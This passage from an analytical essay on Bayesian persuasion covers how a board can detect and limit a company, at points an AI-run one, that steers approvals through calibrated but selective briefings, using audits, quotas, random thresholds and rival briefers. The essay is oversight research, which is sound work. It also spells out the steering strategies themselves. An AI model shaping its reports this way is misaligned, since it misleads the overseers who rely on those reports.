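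Jain and Perchet (2024) show in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that an expert can pass the test while telling less than she knows. In their example, each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8, so an expert who knows this can forecast an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. Over ten days, these forecasts pass the test. Vaguer forecasts of 60 and 40 percent also pass, because it rains on three of the five days with the higher forecast and two of the five with the lower one. Forecasts of 100 and 0 percent fail because they claim more certainty than the expert has.

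In Jain and Perchet's model, the decision maker follows an expert's forecasts as long as she passes a calibration test, and penalizes her heavily if she fails. They prove that an expert who knows the true odds then earns as much in the long run as a briefer with full commitment. So a board that decides to trust any calibrated company may be giving that company the ability to commit that it lacked.

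Calibration doesn't even require knowledge. A company that reported a 30 percent chance of success for every project would be perfectly calibrated.

The auditor might instead check whether the board would have done better by ignoring the briefings. The best plan also passes this test, because the board is at least as accurate under it as it would be if it rejected everything. Jain and Perchet prove that anyone who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as they would by always taking the same action. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) studies a related standard, which requires predictions to be unbiased across all the occasions when they lead to a given action. People who follow such predictions would gain little by replacing one action with another every time they took it, but a self-interested sender can still choose the qualifying predictor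 that benefits it most.

Auditors also have to tolerate some error, and a briefer can use the tolerance. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out how a self-interested forecaster would do so when the reader takes forecasts at face value. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average gap the auditor allows between stated and actual frequencies. For the board, the ceiling on approvals rises from $p/t$ to

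$$A \le \frac{p+\varepsilon}{t}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.05, the company can win approval for 70 projects in 100 instead of 60. It still states a 50 percent chance that each of the 70 is good, but only 30 are. The board then makes 60 correct decisions, ten fewer than it would with no briefing.

Feng and Tang find that if the forecaster cares only about the reader's response, the best use of the tolerance is to exaggerate high probabilities, understate low ones and report middling ones accurately. They point out that researchers have found similar errors in ordinary neural networks. Overconfidence at the extremes is therefore not enough to show that a system is steering.

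### Measuring what calibration misses

The *Brier score* measures both calibration and how well forecasts separate good projects from bad ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a good project counted as 1 and a bad one as 0, so lower scores are better. Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950, and Murphy split it into three parts in 1973. If a forecaster gives the probability $f_k$ on $n_k$ of $N$ occasions, a share $o_k$ of those projects are good, and the overall share is $\bar{o}$, then

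$$\text{Score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Reliability* is the calibration error, so zero is perfect. *Uncertainty* depends only on the mix of projects. *Resolution* measures how far the groups' success rates are from the overall rate, and it is zero if every project gets the same forecast.

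For the board, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Under the company's best plan, reliability is zero and resolution is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, which gives a score of 0.15. Full disclosure has a perfect score of zero and a resolution of 0.21, so the company's briefings have less than a third of the resolution they could have had.

| Reporting plan | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Correct decisions |
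|---|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 70 |
| Pilot study | 0 | 0.045 | 0.165 | 73 |
| Company's best plan | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 70 |
| Merged grades | 0 | 0.064 | 0.146 | 76 |
| All three grades | 0 | 0.069 | 0.141 | 78 |
| Full disclosure | 0 | 0.210 | 0 | 100 |

Reliability is the same in every row, so calibration can't be used to distinguish the plans. Resolution can also be misleading. The company's best plan scores better on resolution than the pilot study, although of the two, only the pilot helps the board. Much of the best plan's resolution comes from identifying with certainty 40 bad projects that the board would have rejected anyway.

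A simpler measure works better for a board that would otherwise reject everything. Each good project it approves adds one correct decision, and each bad project removes one. The net gain is three for the pilot study (24 good, 21 bad) and zero for the company's best plan (30 of each). For any threshold $t$, the gain is proportional to $A(s-t)$, where $A$ is the share of projects approved and $s$ is the success rate among them. The board can calculate this from approved projects alone.

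### Two marks of the best plan

If a company follows its best plan, the success rate among approved projects in the record should equal the board's threshold, and none of the rejected projects should be good. These predictions follow from the propositions about indifference and certainty.

*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) turns such predictions into a formal test. The auditor needs to know the decision maker's prior and payoffs, and how often she chose each option in each state. The auditor doesn't need to know the sender's preferences, or even whether there is a sender. The test is weak for decisions like the board's. A record showing that the board's briefings were informative contradicts persuasion only if the board rejected some good projects. Full disclosure therefore passes the test, because a company that shared the board's aims would choose it.

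The test is stricter if the auditor assumes that the sender cares only about which action the board takes. Mensch's condition then requires both marks to hold exactly in the board's case, which rules out full disclosure. The test also has more power when the auditor has records of several kinds of decision. In one of Mensch's examples, each of three records could come from persuasion, but no single set of sender preferences can explain all three.

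A real company might leave fainter marks. If its only evidence is the pilot study, half of the approved projects are good under its best plan, but so are about 11 percent of the rejected ones. The second mark can still hold if the state is redefined as the most informative result the briefer could produce, as Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest. A company that leaves a safety margin would have a success rate among approved projects a little above the threshold. An auditor should therefore look for a rate that stays close to the threshold and not require an exact match.

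Chance makes even that hard to detect. With 60 approvals and a true success rate of 50 percent, the observed rate has a 95 percent margin of about 13 percentage points either way, so anything from 37 to 63 percent would be unsurprising. That range includes the pilot study's success rate of 53 percent. To narrow the margin to about three points, the difference between the two rates, the board would need about 860 approvals, which would take more than 1,400 projects under the best plan.

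If a board could learn how 40 rejected projects would have turned out, it could learn more from them than from hundreds of approvals. Under the pilot study, about four in every 40 would turn out to be good, and there is only about a 1 percent chance that none would.

### Outcomes that nobody observes or that the company reports

A rejected project usually has no outcome. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court, so the outcome data cover only people the judge released. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers have long known a similar problem as *verification bias*, which arises when only some patients get the definitive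 test that would show whether a diagnosis was right.

Because of the missing outcomes, the board can't see the second mark at all. It also can't calculate resolution or tell a company that rejects only bad projects from one that also rejects good ones.

One way around this is to compare decision makers with different standards. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies this approach. If two committees receive similar projects and one is more lenient, its extra approvals show what happens to some of the projects the other would have rejected. But if the company writes a separate briefing for each committee, their approvals may differ because of the briefings as well as their standards.

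The board could also approve a few rejected projects at random. If it approved 20, all of them would turn out to be bad only about one time in ten under the pilot study, but every time under the company's best plan. To get this evidence, the board would have to pay for 20 bad projects.

Outcomes are even less useful if the company reports them, because it can mislead the board without lying by choosing what counts as success. If a good project always meets the chosen measure and a bad one meets it a third of the time, the board will see 40 successes among 60 approvals and conclude that two thirds of the approved projects were good. The record can also mislead if truthful reports of failure arrive years late, as in the example of the failing projects, because it will omit most of the recent failures. An auditor therefore needs a definition of success that someone other than the company chose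 before the project began.

### An honest company can leave the same record

Even if the board solves all these problems and finds both marks, the company could still be honest. Its review might catch 40 of every 70 bad projects and be unable to distinguish the other 30 from good ones. If the company reports every result in full, the board will receive the same reports, make the same decisions and see the same outcomes as under the best plan. The board therefore cannot tell from these data whether the company is honest or steering.

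The marks are still some evidence, because an honest company would land near the threshold only by chance. Suppose the auditor thinks an honest company's success rate among approved projects is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. With 60 approvals, an honest company would then have about a 26 percent chance of an observed rate between 37 and 63 percent, compared with 95 percent for a steering company. An observed rate in this range therefore multiplies the odds of steering by between three and four. An auditor who initially thought steering was 20 percent likely would now put it at just under 50 percent, which might justify investigating the company but not concluding that it steered.

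To do better, the auditor needs information from outside the ordinary record. She can get some by changing the conditions under which the company writes its briefings, and some from the company's files.

### Changing the threshold

A board can help distinguish steering from a weak review by announcing a new threshold for how much evidence it requires. If a steering company believes the threshold, its best plan changes, whereas the quality of a weak review does not.

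| Board's threshold | Steering company: recommended projects | Steering company: success rate | Honest company: projects that pass review | Honest company: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 40% | 60 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50% | 60 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 60% | 60 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 75% | 60 | 50% |

The board can detect a change in the threshold without waiting for outcomes, because the number of recommendations changes at once. Chance alone would not normally produce a fall from 60 to 40 recommendations between two batches of 100 projects, but it could produce a fall from 60 to 50, so detecting a small change in the threshold would take several hundred projects.

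A company that expects the test could keep its evidence the same, but it would lose every approval if the threshold rose to 0.6 and miss out on 15 more if it fell to 0.4. A company can therefore hide its steering more easily when the board lowers the threshold. Lowering it also risks worse decisions, because the board would be correct in only 55 of 100 cases if the company changed its evidence in response.

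Evidence can improve for an innocent reason when the threshold rises. Research costs money, and an honest company might do more of it for a board that has become harder to satisfy. So the auditor should check both whether the success rate among approved projects moves and where it ends up. A company that weighs the cost of a study against its benefit to the board will pay only for studies that improve decisions, so its success rate should be above the threshold both before and after the change. Under the steering company's best plan, the rate rises only to the new threshold.

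Mensch compares persuasion with this kind of costly but honest research and finds that each can produce records the other can't. In one example, a decision maker is fully informed about one choice and completely uninformed about a similar one in which information would be worth more to her. Someone gathering information for her benefit, at the same cost in both cases, would never inform her this way, but a sender might if he wanted her informed about only one of the choices.

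The test gives a clear prediction for a yes-or-no decision about good and bad projects, but not for every decision. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) examines which changes in a sender's payoff lead it to choose more informative evidence. The answer depends on further properties of the payoff, and a change in the prior has no dependable effect in general. An auditor should therefore change the threshold for one kind of project instead of comparing kinds with different base rates. Senders in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues responded less to a higher threshold than the theory predicts, so a weak response doesn't rule out steering by a company.

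### What the company knew, and what it chose not to learn

The company's internal forecasts are more direct evidence. If the company knew which projects were good, those forecasts would have a resolution of 0.21, compared with 0.06 for its briefings. An honest company with a weak review would have a resolution of 0.06 for both. More simply, the auditor can check whether the company's files rate some of the 60 projects that received an "approve" much lower than others. This check requires no outcome data.

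Jain and Perchet give an example of such a gap. A financial platform forecasts whether a market will be in a high or low state, and its model always puts the probability of a high state at either 5 or 95 percent. The platform values both its reputation for precision and the time users spend on it, but precise forecasts reduce that time. For some weights on these two aims, its best calibrated strategy is to announce only 15 or 85 percent. One time in nine, it announces 85 when the model's forecast is 5, or 15 when the model's forecast is 95. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but by Murphy's formula the resolution falls from about 0.20 to 0.12. Users who saw only the announcements and the outcomes could not tell that the platform was able to give better forecasts.

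The comparison requires forecasts that the company recorded before it wrote the briefing and can't edit afterward. An AI-run company may be able to provide these more easily than one run by people, because its systems can log every query and draft. But a company that expects an auditor to read its files has a reason not to make precise forecasts.

For that case, the auditor can list the studies the company could have run and didn't. In the farm example, the board made 73 correct decisions with either the lenient or the strict measure. If the measures' errors are independent and the company had reported both results for every project, the board would have approved only projects that passed both. It would have made about 77 correct decisions, but approvals would have fallen from 45 under the lenient measure to about 12. A company that uses only the lenient measure holds back no result, and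 its internal forecasts match its briefings, so the evidence of steering is that it never used the strict measure as well.

A missing study is suspicious only if it was worth its cost. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyzes a party that does costly research to win an evaluator's approval. As a benchmark for each arrangement, it uses the research that a single statistician would do if her payoff were the sum of both sides' payoffs. An auditor could apply the same standard to each study on the list. One skipped study proves little, since any company has to stop doing research at some point. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation if the company repeatedly skips cheap studies that would have reduced approvals and runs similar ones that would increase them.

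### How an approval threshold shaped clinical-trial results

Drug development has many of the records this kind of audit needs. Companies test a drug on a small group of patients in phase II and a larger group in phase III, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on phase III when deciding whether to approve it. A result usually counts as statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 percent, meaning that a result at least that strong would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the drug made no difference. Companies report their results to a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov.

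Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, analyzed 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in the registry. They found no spike of results that only just reached significance, a pattern that earlier researchers had found in academic journals and attributed to inflated results. But in phase III trials by smaller companies, the number of results jumped at the significance threshold and stayed high beyond it, which suggests that some of these companies didn't report insignificant results. The jump appeared only for primary outcomes, which matter most for approval.

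The share of significant results in industry trials also rose from 45.7 percent in phase II to 70.6 percent in phase III, while it stayed at about 35 percent in trials by universities, government agencies and other sponsors outside industry. Hidden failures could explain the rise, but so could *selective continuation*, in which companies drop drugs with poor phase II results. Dropping these drugs saves money and spares patients from pointless trials.

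To separate these explanations, Adda and colleagues linked phase II trials to later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result, then gave more weight to the phase II results that made continuing more likely. This showed how many significant results phase III would have had if selective continuation were the only cause of the rise.

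| Sponsor | Rise in significant results (points) | Explained by selective continuation | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest companies | 21.9 | 18.5 | 3.4 |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 | 7.4 | 18.4 |

The unexplained part is small enough to be due to chance for the ten largest companies, but not for the smaller ones. The smaller companies were also more likely to continue after weak results, which makes their high success rate in phase III harder to explain. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose.

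The phase II results serve here as the company's internal forecasts. Without them, an auditor would have seen a similar excess of successes at both groups of companies and might have suspected both equally. The method assumes that a drug's phase III result will on average be as strong as a similar phase II result. A larger trial can produce a stronger result from the same real effect, which might account for some of the unexplained part of the excess, but this should have affected the largest companies too.

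Careless record-keeping can also look like misconduct. One sponsor, Colgate Palmolive, reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, apparently because it entered the cutoff instead of the actual figure. Adda and colleagues excluded its trials, which would otherwise have created a false spike at 0.05.

These tests are better at finding hidden or altered results than at finding steering through the choice of study. A sponsor that designs a trial to favor its drug raises the odds of a significant result without fixing the result, so its p-values needn't cluster at the threshold. If the sponsor used equally favorable designs in both phases, comparing the phases wouldn't reveal the steering either. An auditor would have to compare the trials the sponsor ran with the ones it could have run.

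## Changing the principal's standards, checks and predictability

The board may never be able to tell from the record of briefings and outcomes whether a company is steering it or just has a weak review, but it can protect itself without knowing. A company that wants approvals designs its briefings around how the board responds to them, so if the board responds differently, the company has to change the briefings.

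### Committing to a stricter standard

Suppose the board announces that it will approve only projects that are at least 90 percent likely to be good. The company can then get at most 33.3 projects in 100 approved (0.3/0.9), down from 60. Its best plan recommends the 30 good projects and only 3.3 bad ones, so the board decides correctly 96.7 times in 100 instead of 70. Smaller increases in the standard also help. With a standard of $t$, the board makes $30(1-t)/t$ mistakes in 100, which is 20 at a standard of 0.6 and 10 at 0.75.

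The board will find it hard to keep to 0.9, because a wrong decision is no worse for it than before. When a project has a 0.6 chance of being good, the board is right 60 percent of the time if it approves and 40 percent if it rejects. A company that doubts that the board will keep to 0.9 can aim for 0.6 and recommend 50 projects in 100. The board then decides correctly on 80 of the 100 if it approves those 50, and on 70 if it rejects them.

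Refusing can still be worthwhile if many more projects are coming. It costs the board ten correct decisions in the first 100 projects. If it convinces the company to meet the 0.9 standard from then on, the board makes about 17 more correct decisions in every later 100 than it would by giving in. (The company can't tempt the board with its original plan, because refusing a project at exactly 0.5 costs nothing.)

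Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, argue that the standard theory combines two separate advantages of the briefer. It knows the state, and it proposes its plan first, so the principal can only accept the plan or ignore it. In a long relationship, the briefer need not go first. The principal could instead announce which plans she will act on and ignore reports produced under any other plan.

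One of their examples is a principal who demands a payoff at least as high as the briefer's. This wouldn't help the board, which already scores 70 to the company's 60 under the company's best plan. The board should instead compare what each side gains over having no briefing. Under that plan, the board gains nothing and the company gains 60. If the board demands a gain at least as large as the company's, the company can't get any bad projects approved. The company then does best by disclosing everything, which gains each side 30.

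Lin and colleagues had language models play both sides of a repeated persuasion game to test the value of proposing first. A player could earn at most 0.67. With OpenAI's o3, the proposer earned 0.66 on average when the same side always proposed, and 0.49 when the sides took turns. The researchers told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the result is weak evidence of how firmly a human board would hold out. The company can also try to go first by announcing a plan and refusing to revise it.

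A strict standard leads the board to make fewer correct decisions if the company is honest but its evidence is too weak to meet it. Under a 0.9 standard, the board would reject every project and be right 70 times, instead of 73 with the pilot study and 78 with the three-grade review. The loss is largest when good evidence falls just short of the standard. If an honest review passed every good project and only 10 of the 70 bad ones, a recommended project would have a 0.75 probability of being good, and rejecting them all would result in 20 fewer correct decisions.

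### Punishing poor evidence or fixing the number of approvals

The board could avoid some of this loss by judging the company's plan as well as the individual report. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, study a principal who commits to a decision rule before the briefer chooses its evidence. Under one such rule, known as "shoot the agent", the principal acts on the reports if the briefer uses the most informative plan available, and otherwise takes the action the briefer likes least. The board would reject everything unless the company used its most informative plan.

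This works perfectly if the board knows what the best available evidence is. If the board demands full disclosure from a company that has only the three-grade review, it will punish the company for not doing something it can't do, and will make eight fewer correct decisions in every 100.

A *quota rule* requires the board to know less. The board decides in advance to approve, say, 30 projects in every 100, and uses the briefings only to choose which ones. Bergemann and colleagues compare this to a chief executive who will dismiss a tenth of each division whatever the managers' evaluations show. The company gets 30 approvals whatever it reports, so it has no reason to make bad projects look acceptable. If it cares even slightly about the quality of approved projects, it will give the board its best evidence. The company in the running example doesn't care at all, so the board might have to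 add a small bonus for approved projects that turn out good.

The drawback is that a quota sometimes forces the board to approve or reject a project against its own judgment. With the three-grade review, a quota of 30 would reduce the board's correct decisions by less than one in 100. If the company had no evidence, the board would have to approve 30 projects at random and would be right 58 times in 100 instead of 70. Even with full disclosure, it would make three or four mistakes per 100 because the number of good projects varies from batch to batch.

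Bergemann and colleagues prove that when a principal knows neither the briefer's bias nor which studies it has available, the right quota minimizes how far she can fall short of the best possible result. By their formulas, the board should approve 22 or 23 projects in 100. It then makes at most about nine fewer correct decisions than it could have made with the company's best evidence, compared with up to 30 fewer if it decides case by case.

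The proof assumes that the company is biased only toward one decision or the other. If the company might profit more from bad projects than from good ones, the best quota by the same criterion is the one suited to the least informative evidence the company might have. If the company might have no evidence, the board should approve nothing.

### Checking some projects independently

Suppose the board fully investigates a random 25 of every 100 projects before deciding. It is right about all 25 of those and about 70 percent of the other 75, so its accuracy rises from 70 to 77.5 percent. Approvals fall from 60 to 52.5 per 100 projects.

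These checks correct mistakes without changing the company's behavior, because its best plan for the unchecked projects is the same as before. The board can correct more mistakes with the same number of checks by checking only projects that the company recommends, since the ones it rejects are all bad. If the board checks 25 of the 60 recommended projects, it will find 12 or 13 bad ones and make the right decision on about 82.5 projects in 100. Each of these checks adds half a correct decision on average, so a check is worthwhile if it costs less than half the value of a correct decision.

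The ability to investigate can help the board even if the board never uses it. In an example from *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021), a judge has time to consult either her own source of information or the prosecutor, but not both. The prosecutor must therefore offer evidence at least as valuable to her as her own source. If the board could run the pilot study itself and be right 73 times in 100, the company would have to match that accuracy. Its best plan would then be to recommend 30 good projects and 27 bad ones.

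A company that plans for the worst case might disclose much more. In *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, Dworczak and Pavan (2022) consider a briefer that doesn't know what else the principal might learn. The briefer first finds the plans with the best guaranteed result, then picks the one that does best if the principal learns nothing else.

The company's usual best plan does very badly in the worst case. Suppose an outside reviewer confirms that one of the 60 recommended projects is good and says nothing about the rest. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are good, so the board's probability for each of them falls to 0.49 and it rejects all 59. The company gets one approval instead of 60. A safety margin would help, but a reviewer who confirmed more of the good projects could overcome it. Full disclosure guarantees 30 approvals because it leaves nothing for anyone else to reveal.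 Dworczak and Pavan prove that it is the only robust plan in the original prosecutor example, which has the same structure as this one.

Someone who fears outside information doesn't always disclose everything. In one three-state example, the defendant is innocent, guilty of a misdemeanor or guilty of a felony, and the judge chooses a sentence as well as a verdict. The cautious prosecutor identifies every innocent defendant but doesn't reveal which crime a guilty one committed. If the board also set budgets, a cautious company might likewise identify every bad project but stay vague about how good the others were.

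Fact-checking could also encourage silence. Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, model a briefer that expects further information to follow only if it reports something. The board rejects new projects by default, so silence about one would gain the company nothing. But if the board will continue a project by default, silence may be the company's safest choice. The board should therefore also check projects it has heard nothing about.

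### Keeping the threshold unpredictable

The company aims for a posterior of 0.5 because it knows that the board approves at 0.5. Suppose it instead thinks the board's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A posterior of 0.7 then has a 70 percent chance of meeting the threshold. In general, a posterior of $\mu$ wins approval with probability $\mu$, so the company's payoff graph is a straight line instead of a step. The expected number of approvals depends only on the average posterior, which Bayes plausibility fixes at 0.3. Every plan, including full disclosure and saying nothing, therefore wins an average of 30 approvals per 100 projects.

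This removes the company's reason to steer but gives it no reason to inform the board. If the board drew its threshold this way and the company said nothing, the board would approve 30 percent of projects at random and decide correctly only 58 percent of the time.

Other beliefs about the threshold have different effects. The table assumes that the board's threshold varies in the way the company expects.

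| Threshold the company expects | Posterior it aims for | Approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 50 | 80 |
| From 0 to 1, most likely near 0.5 | 0.71 | 35 | 85 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | No preference | 30 | 58 to 100 |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | No preference up to 0.5 | 60 | 46 to 70 |

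(In the third row, the likelihood falls in a straight line on either side of 0.5.) A little uncertainty around 0.5 is enough to help the board, because the company would rather meet the strictest likely threshold than risk a rejection. Uncertainty that makes the board seem lenient hurts it.

A condition from Dworczak and Kolotilin shows how strict the board must seem. Full disclosure is the company's best plan if the straight line between its payoffs at the two certainties is never below its payoff graph. Here, that means the chance of a threshold at or below $\mu$ must be no more than $\mu$, for every $\mu$. Thresholds drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1 satisfy this condition and never require the board to approve a project that is more likely bad than good.

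In these examples, drawing thresholds from that range is also better than a fixed standard of 0.9. A steering company then discloses everything, so the board is right 100 times instead of 96.7. With an honest company's three-grade review, the board is right about 73 times, compared with 70 under the fixed standard and 78 with its original threshold of 0.5. But the board needs the same resolve, because it still has to reject a project at 0.7 when it has drawn a threshold of 0.8.

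The board also has to keep drawing new thresholds, because a company could work out a fixed secret one by watching the votes on about a dozen projects. Asking the board directly would help the company less. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) proves that for a yes-or-no decision, a briefer gains nothing by asking the principal about her preferences and tailoring its evidence to her answer. She would give whatever answer got her the most useful evidence. The result requires payoffs that are linear in the state, and it doesn't protect a board that answers truthfully.

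Kolotilin and colleagues also consider projects whose quality varies along a scale. Suppose the principal's possible thresholds follow a "log-concave" distribution, such as a bell curve or a uniform distribution. A briefer that wants approvals then reveals the exact quality of every project below some cutoff and groups together all those above it. If all the principal's possible thresholds become stricter in the same way, the cutoff rises and she learns more. So an unpredictable board may still receive exact reports on weak projects but the same top grade for all the strong ones.

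A company that doesn't know the board's threshold can still limit how much its approval rate suffers, because it knows that the board prefers good projects to bad ones. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) shows that a briefer that knows only how the principal ranks the states can always get within about 37 percentage points of the approval rate it could have achieved by knowing her payoffs.

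### Fixing the studies and the reporting

So far the company has chosen the evidence. If the board wants to choose it instead, it has to fix both which studies the company runs and how the company reports them, because the company can steer the board's decision by controlling either one. Even if the company must report every result, it can choose a study that passes three in seven bad projects. If the board fixes only the study, the company can rerun it and report only the favorable result.

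The company can still steer a board that knows about the reruns and allows for them. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, a briefer that picks which result to disclose can design its studies so that the principal, after discounting for the selection, ends up with the same beliefs as under the briefer's best plan. For example, the company could use a review that passes every good project and only 24 percent of bad ones, which looks much stricter than one that passes three in seven bad projects. But if the company runs the review twice on each project and reports any pass, about 43 percent of bad projects pass, and the board again approves 60 projects in 100.

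The board might do better if it doesn't know whether the company can run extra studies. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that the briefer can fall short of its full commitment payoff only if that payoff exceeds what it would get from full disclosure and the principal is seriously unsure whether the briefer can run more experiments. The company meets the first condition, since it gets 60 approvals with commitment and 30 with full disclosure. But the board of an AI-run company probably has little doubt that the company can run another analysis.

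A practical rule is to require certain studies and allow others only if the company registers them beforehand and reports every result. If the board requires the pilot study, the board's accuracy can't fall below 73, because additional evidence never lowers a rational decision maker's expected score. But its accuracy might not rise, because the company can add a second review that raises 12 of the 55 projects with unfavorable pilot results, 6 good and 6 bad, to even odds. The company then gets 57 approvals, and the board is still right 73 times.

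To prevent this, the board would have to choose the additional studies too, so it would need to know which studies are possible. If it had required both the lenient and the strict measure from the earlier example, it would have decided correctly about 77 times. A board that chooses badly loses the benefit of the company's knowledge of which study suits which project.

### Demanding all the raw evidence

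A board that doesn't trust the company's summaries could ask for all the data behind them. The company then couldn't merge grades or withhold results, but the board still wouldn't have evidence that the company never collected. The usual objection is that nobody has time to read it all.

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020), in *Attention Management*, show that the objection has some force even when the adviser has no aims of its own. Their adviser wants the reader to make good decisions but ignores the effort that reading takes. If the reader has only one issue to consider, giving her all the information is always best. With several issues, the adviser may do better by leaving out some information so that the reader attends to the rest. Their *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) includes an example with three states in which the best disclosure distorts information when attention takes moderate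 effort. As the effort required rises, the best disclosure switches abruptly from downplaying the state to exaggerating it.

An omission, or even a slant, therefore does not prove that the company is steering. This defense is weaker when the briefing covers one question, such as whether a product works, than when it covers costs, legal risks and demand together.

The board can meet the objection by having the company submit a short briefing and a complete file for every project, then choosing which files to read once they are all in. If each file shows whether its project is good and the board has time to read 20 files for every 100 projects, it should read files on recommended projects. It will find about ten bad ones and be right 80 times in 100. If it replaced the briefings with 20 files picked at random and rejected every project it hadn't read about, it would be right only 76 times.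 The board could have another AI system read the remaining files, but that system would be a second briefer.

### What the board needs to know

The table ranks the steps from the least demanding to the most demanding in what the board needs to know.

| Step | What the board needs to know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sample of projects | How to establish whether a project is good | The investigations |
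| Fix the number of approvals | The share of projects that are good, and which ones look best | Some decisions against its own judgment |
| Vary a strict threshold | The company's reporting plan, and that it wants approvals | Rejecting some worthwhile projects |
| Commit to a fixed high standard | The same, and how strong the company's evidence can be | Rejecting all projects that fall short |
| Demand the raw evidence | What a complete file contains and how to interpret it | Time and attention |
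| Fix the studies and reporting | Which studies are possible and how often each one errs | Losing the company's advice on methods |
| Punish anything but the best evidence | The best evidence available and the decision the company likes least | Rejecting everything if it is wrong about either |

The effect of both kinds of threshold depends on the direction of the company's bias. If the company wanted projects rejected, a stricter board would make that easier, and the company could succeed by saying nothing.

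A board that knows very little about its company can start with checks, which provide the information it needs for the other steps. It can check a random sample of all the company's projects to estimate for itself what share are good. By comparing the results with the company's recommendations, it can also estimate how often the company recommends bad projects, which it needs to know before it can apply any standard, such as 0.9.

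## Using several briefers with different aims

Each of these steps leaves the company as the board's only briefer. The board could also hire a critic that earns one point for every project the board rejects, good or bad. The company alone would win its 60 approvals in 100, and the critic alone would say nothing, because the board rejects everything by default. The board would be right 70 times in 100 with either briefer alone, but it can be right every time if it hears from both.

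### A company and a critic

Suppose the company and the critic choose their studies at the same time, each can commission any study of any project, and the board sees every result. Each can then add to what the board knows but can't reduce it.

If the company follows its usual plan, the board sees 60 recommended projects, half of them good. The critic can respond as the outside reviewer did, by confirming one good project, so that the board rejects the other 59. The company would then want a study that exposes one bad project, which leaves 29 good ones among 58 and wins approval for them all. The critic would then want to confirm another good project, and so on. As long as the board is unsure about any group of projects, the critic would gain by revealing more if the board is approving the group, and the company would gain by doing so if the board is rejecting it. Full disclosure is therefore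 the only *equilibrium*, meaning a set of plans in which no briefer would gain by changing only its own plan.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, prove this for their prosecutor and a defense attorney, with the same prior and threshold. They reuse the stretched string from concavification. With two or more briefers, a posterior can occur in equilibrium only if every briefer's payoff graph touches its own string there. The company's graph touches its string at 0 and from 0.5 upward, and the critic's touches its string below 0.5 and at 1, so only the posteriors 0 and 1 can occur in equilibrium.

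The result weakens if the two sides share an interest in secrecy. In a second version of the trial, the defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the court doesn't know whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. Both attorneys want to keep terrorist groups guessing about the CIA's methods. If they care about this only a little, the trial still reveals everything, and if they care a great deal, neither reveals anything. In between, the trial can leave the judge's probability at 0.25 or 0.75. With a prior of 0.3, she would then be right 75 times in 100, compared with 70 if she saw no evidence.

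### When competition reveals more than collusion

The critic is useful because it can study anything the company can. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) generalizes this point by comparing what competing briefers reveal with what they would reveal if they colluded to maximize their total payoff. If each briefer, whatever the others reveal, can bring about alone any more informative outcome that the whole group could produce, then collusion never reveals more than competition, whatever the briefers want. If this condition fails, collusion reveals more for some aims.

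Collusion between briefers would not reveal more than competition. If it did, at least one briefer would have to prefer the collusive outcome. That briefer could produce the extra information alone, so the competitive outcome would not be an equilibrium.

In their example of failure, two drug companies can each test only their own drug. Each drug has a 20 percent chance of being highly effective for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. The table shows each company's share of patients.

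| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals everything | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both reveal everything. Competition would also inform patients if each company could test the other's drug, because each would gladly publish its rival's failures. A board that asks each division to brief it on that division's own projects has the same problem as the patients, and it could learn more by letting every division study every project.

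Restricting briefers to their own proposals is sometimes less harmful. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar briefers compete for a principal's business by disclosing the quality of their own proposals. Each discloses more as the number of briefers grows, approaching full disclosure in the limit.

### An extra briefer can reduce what the board learns

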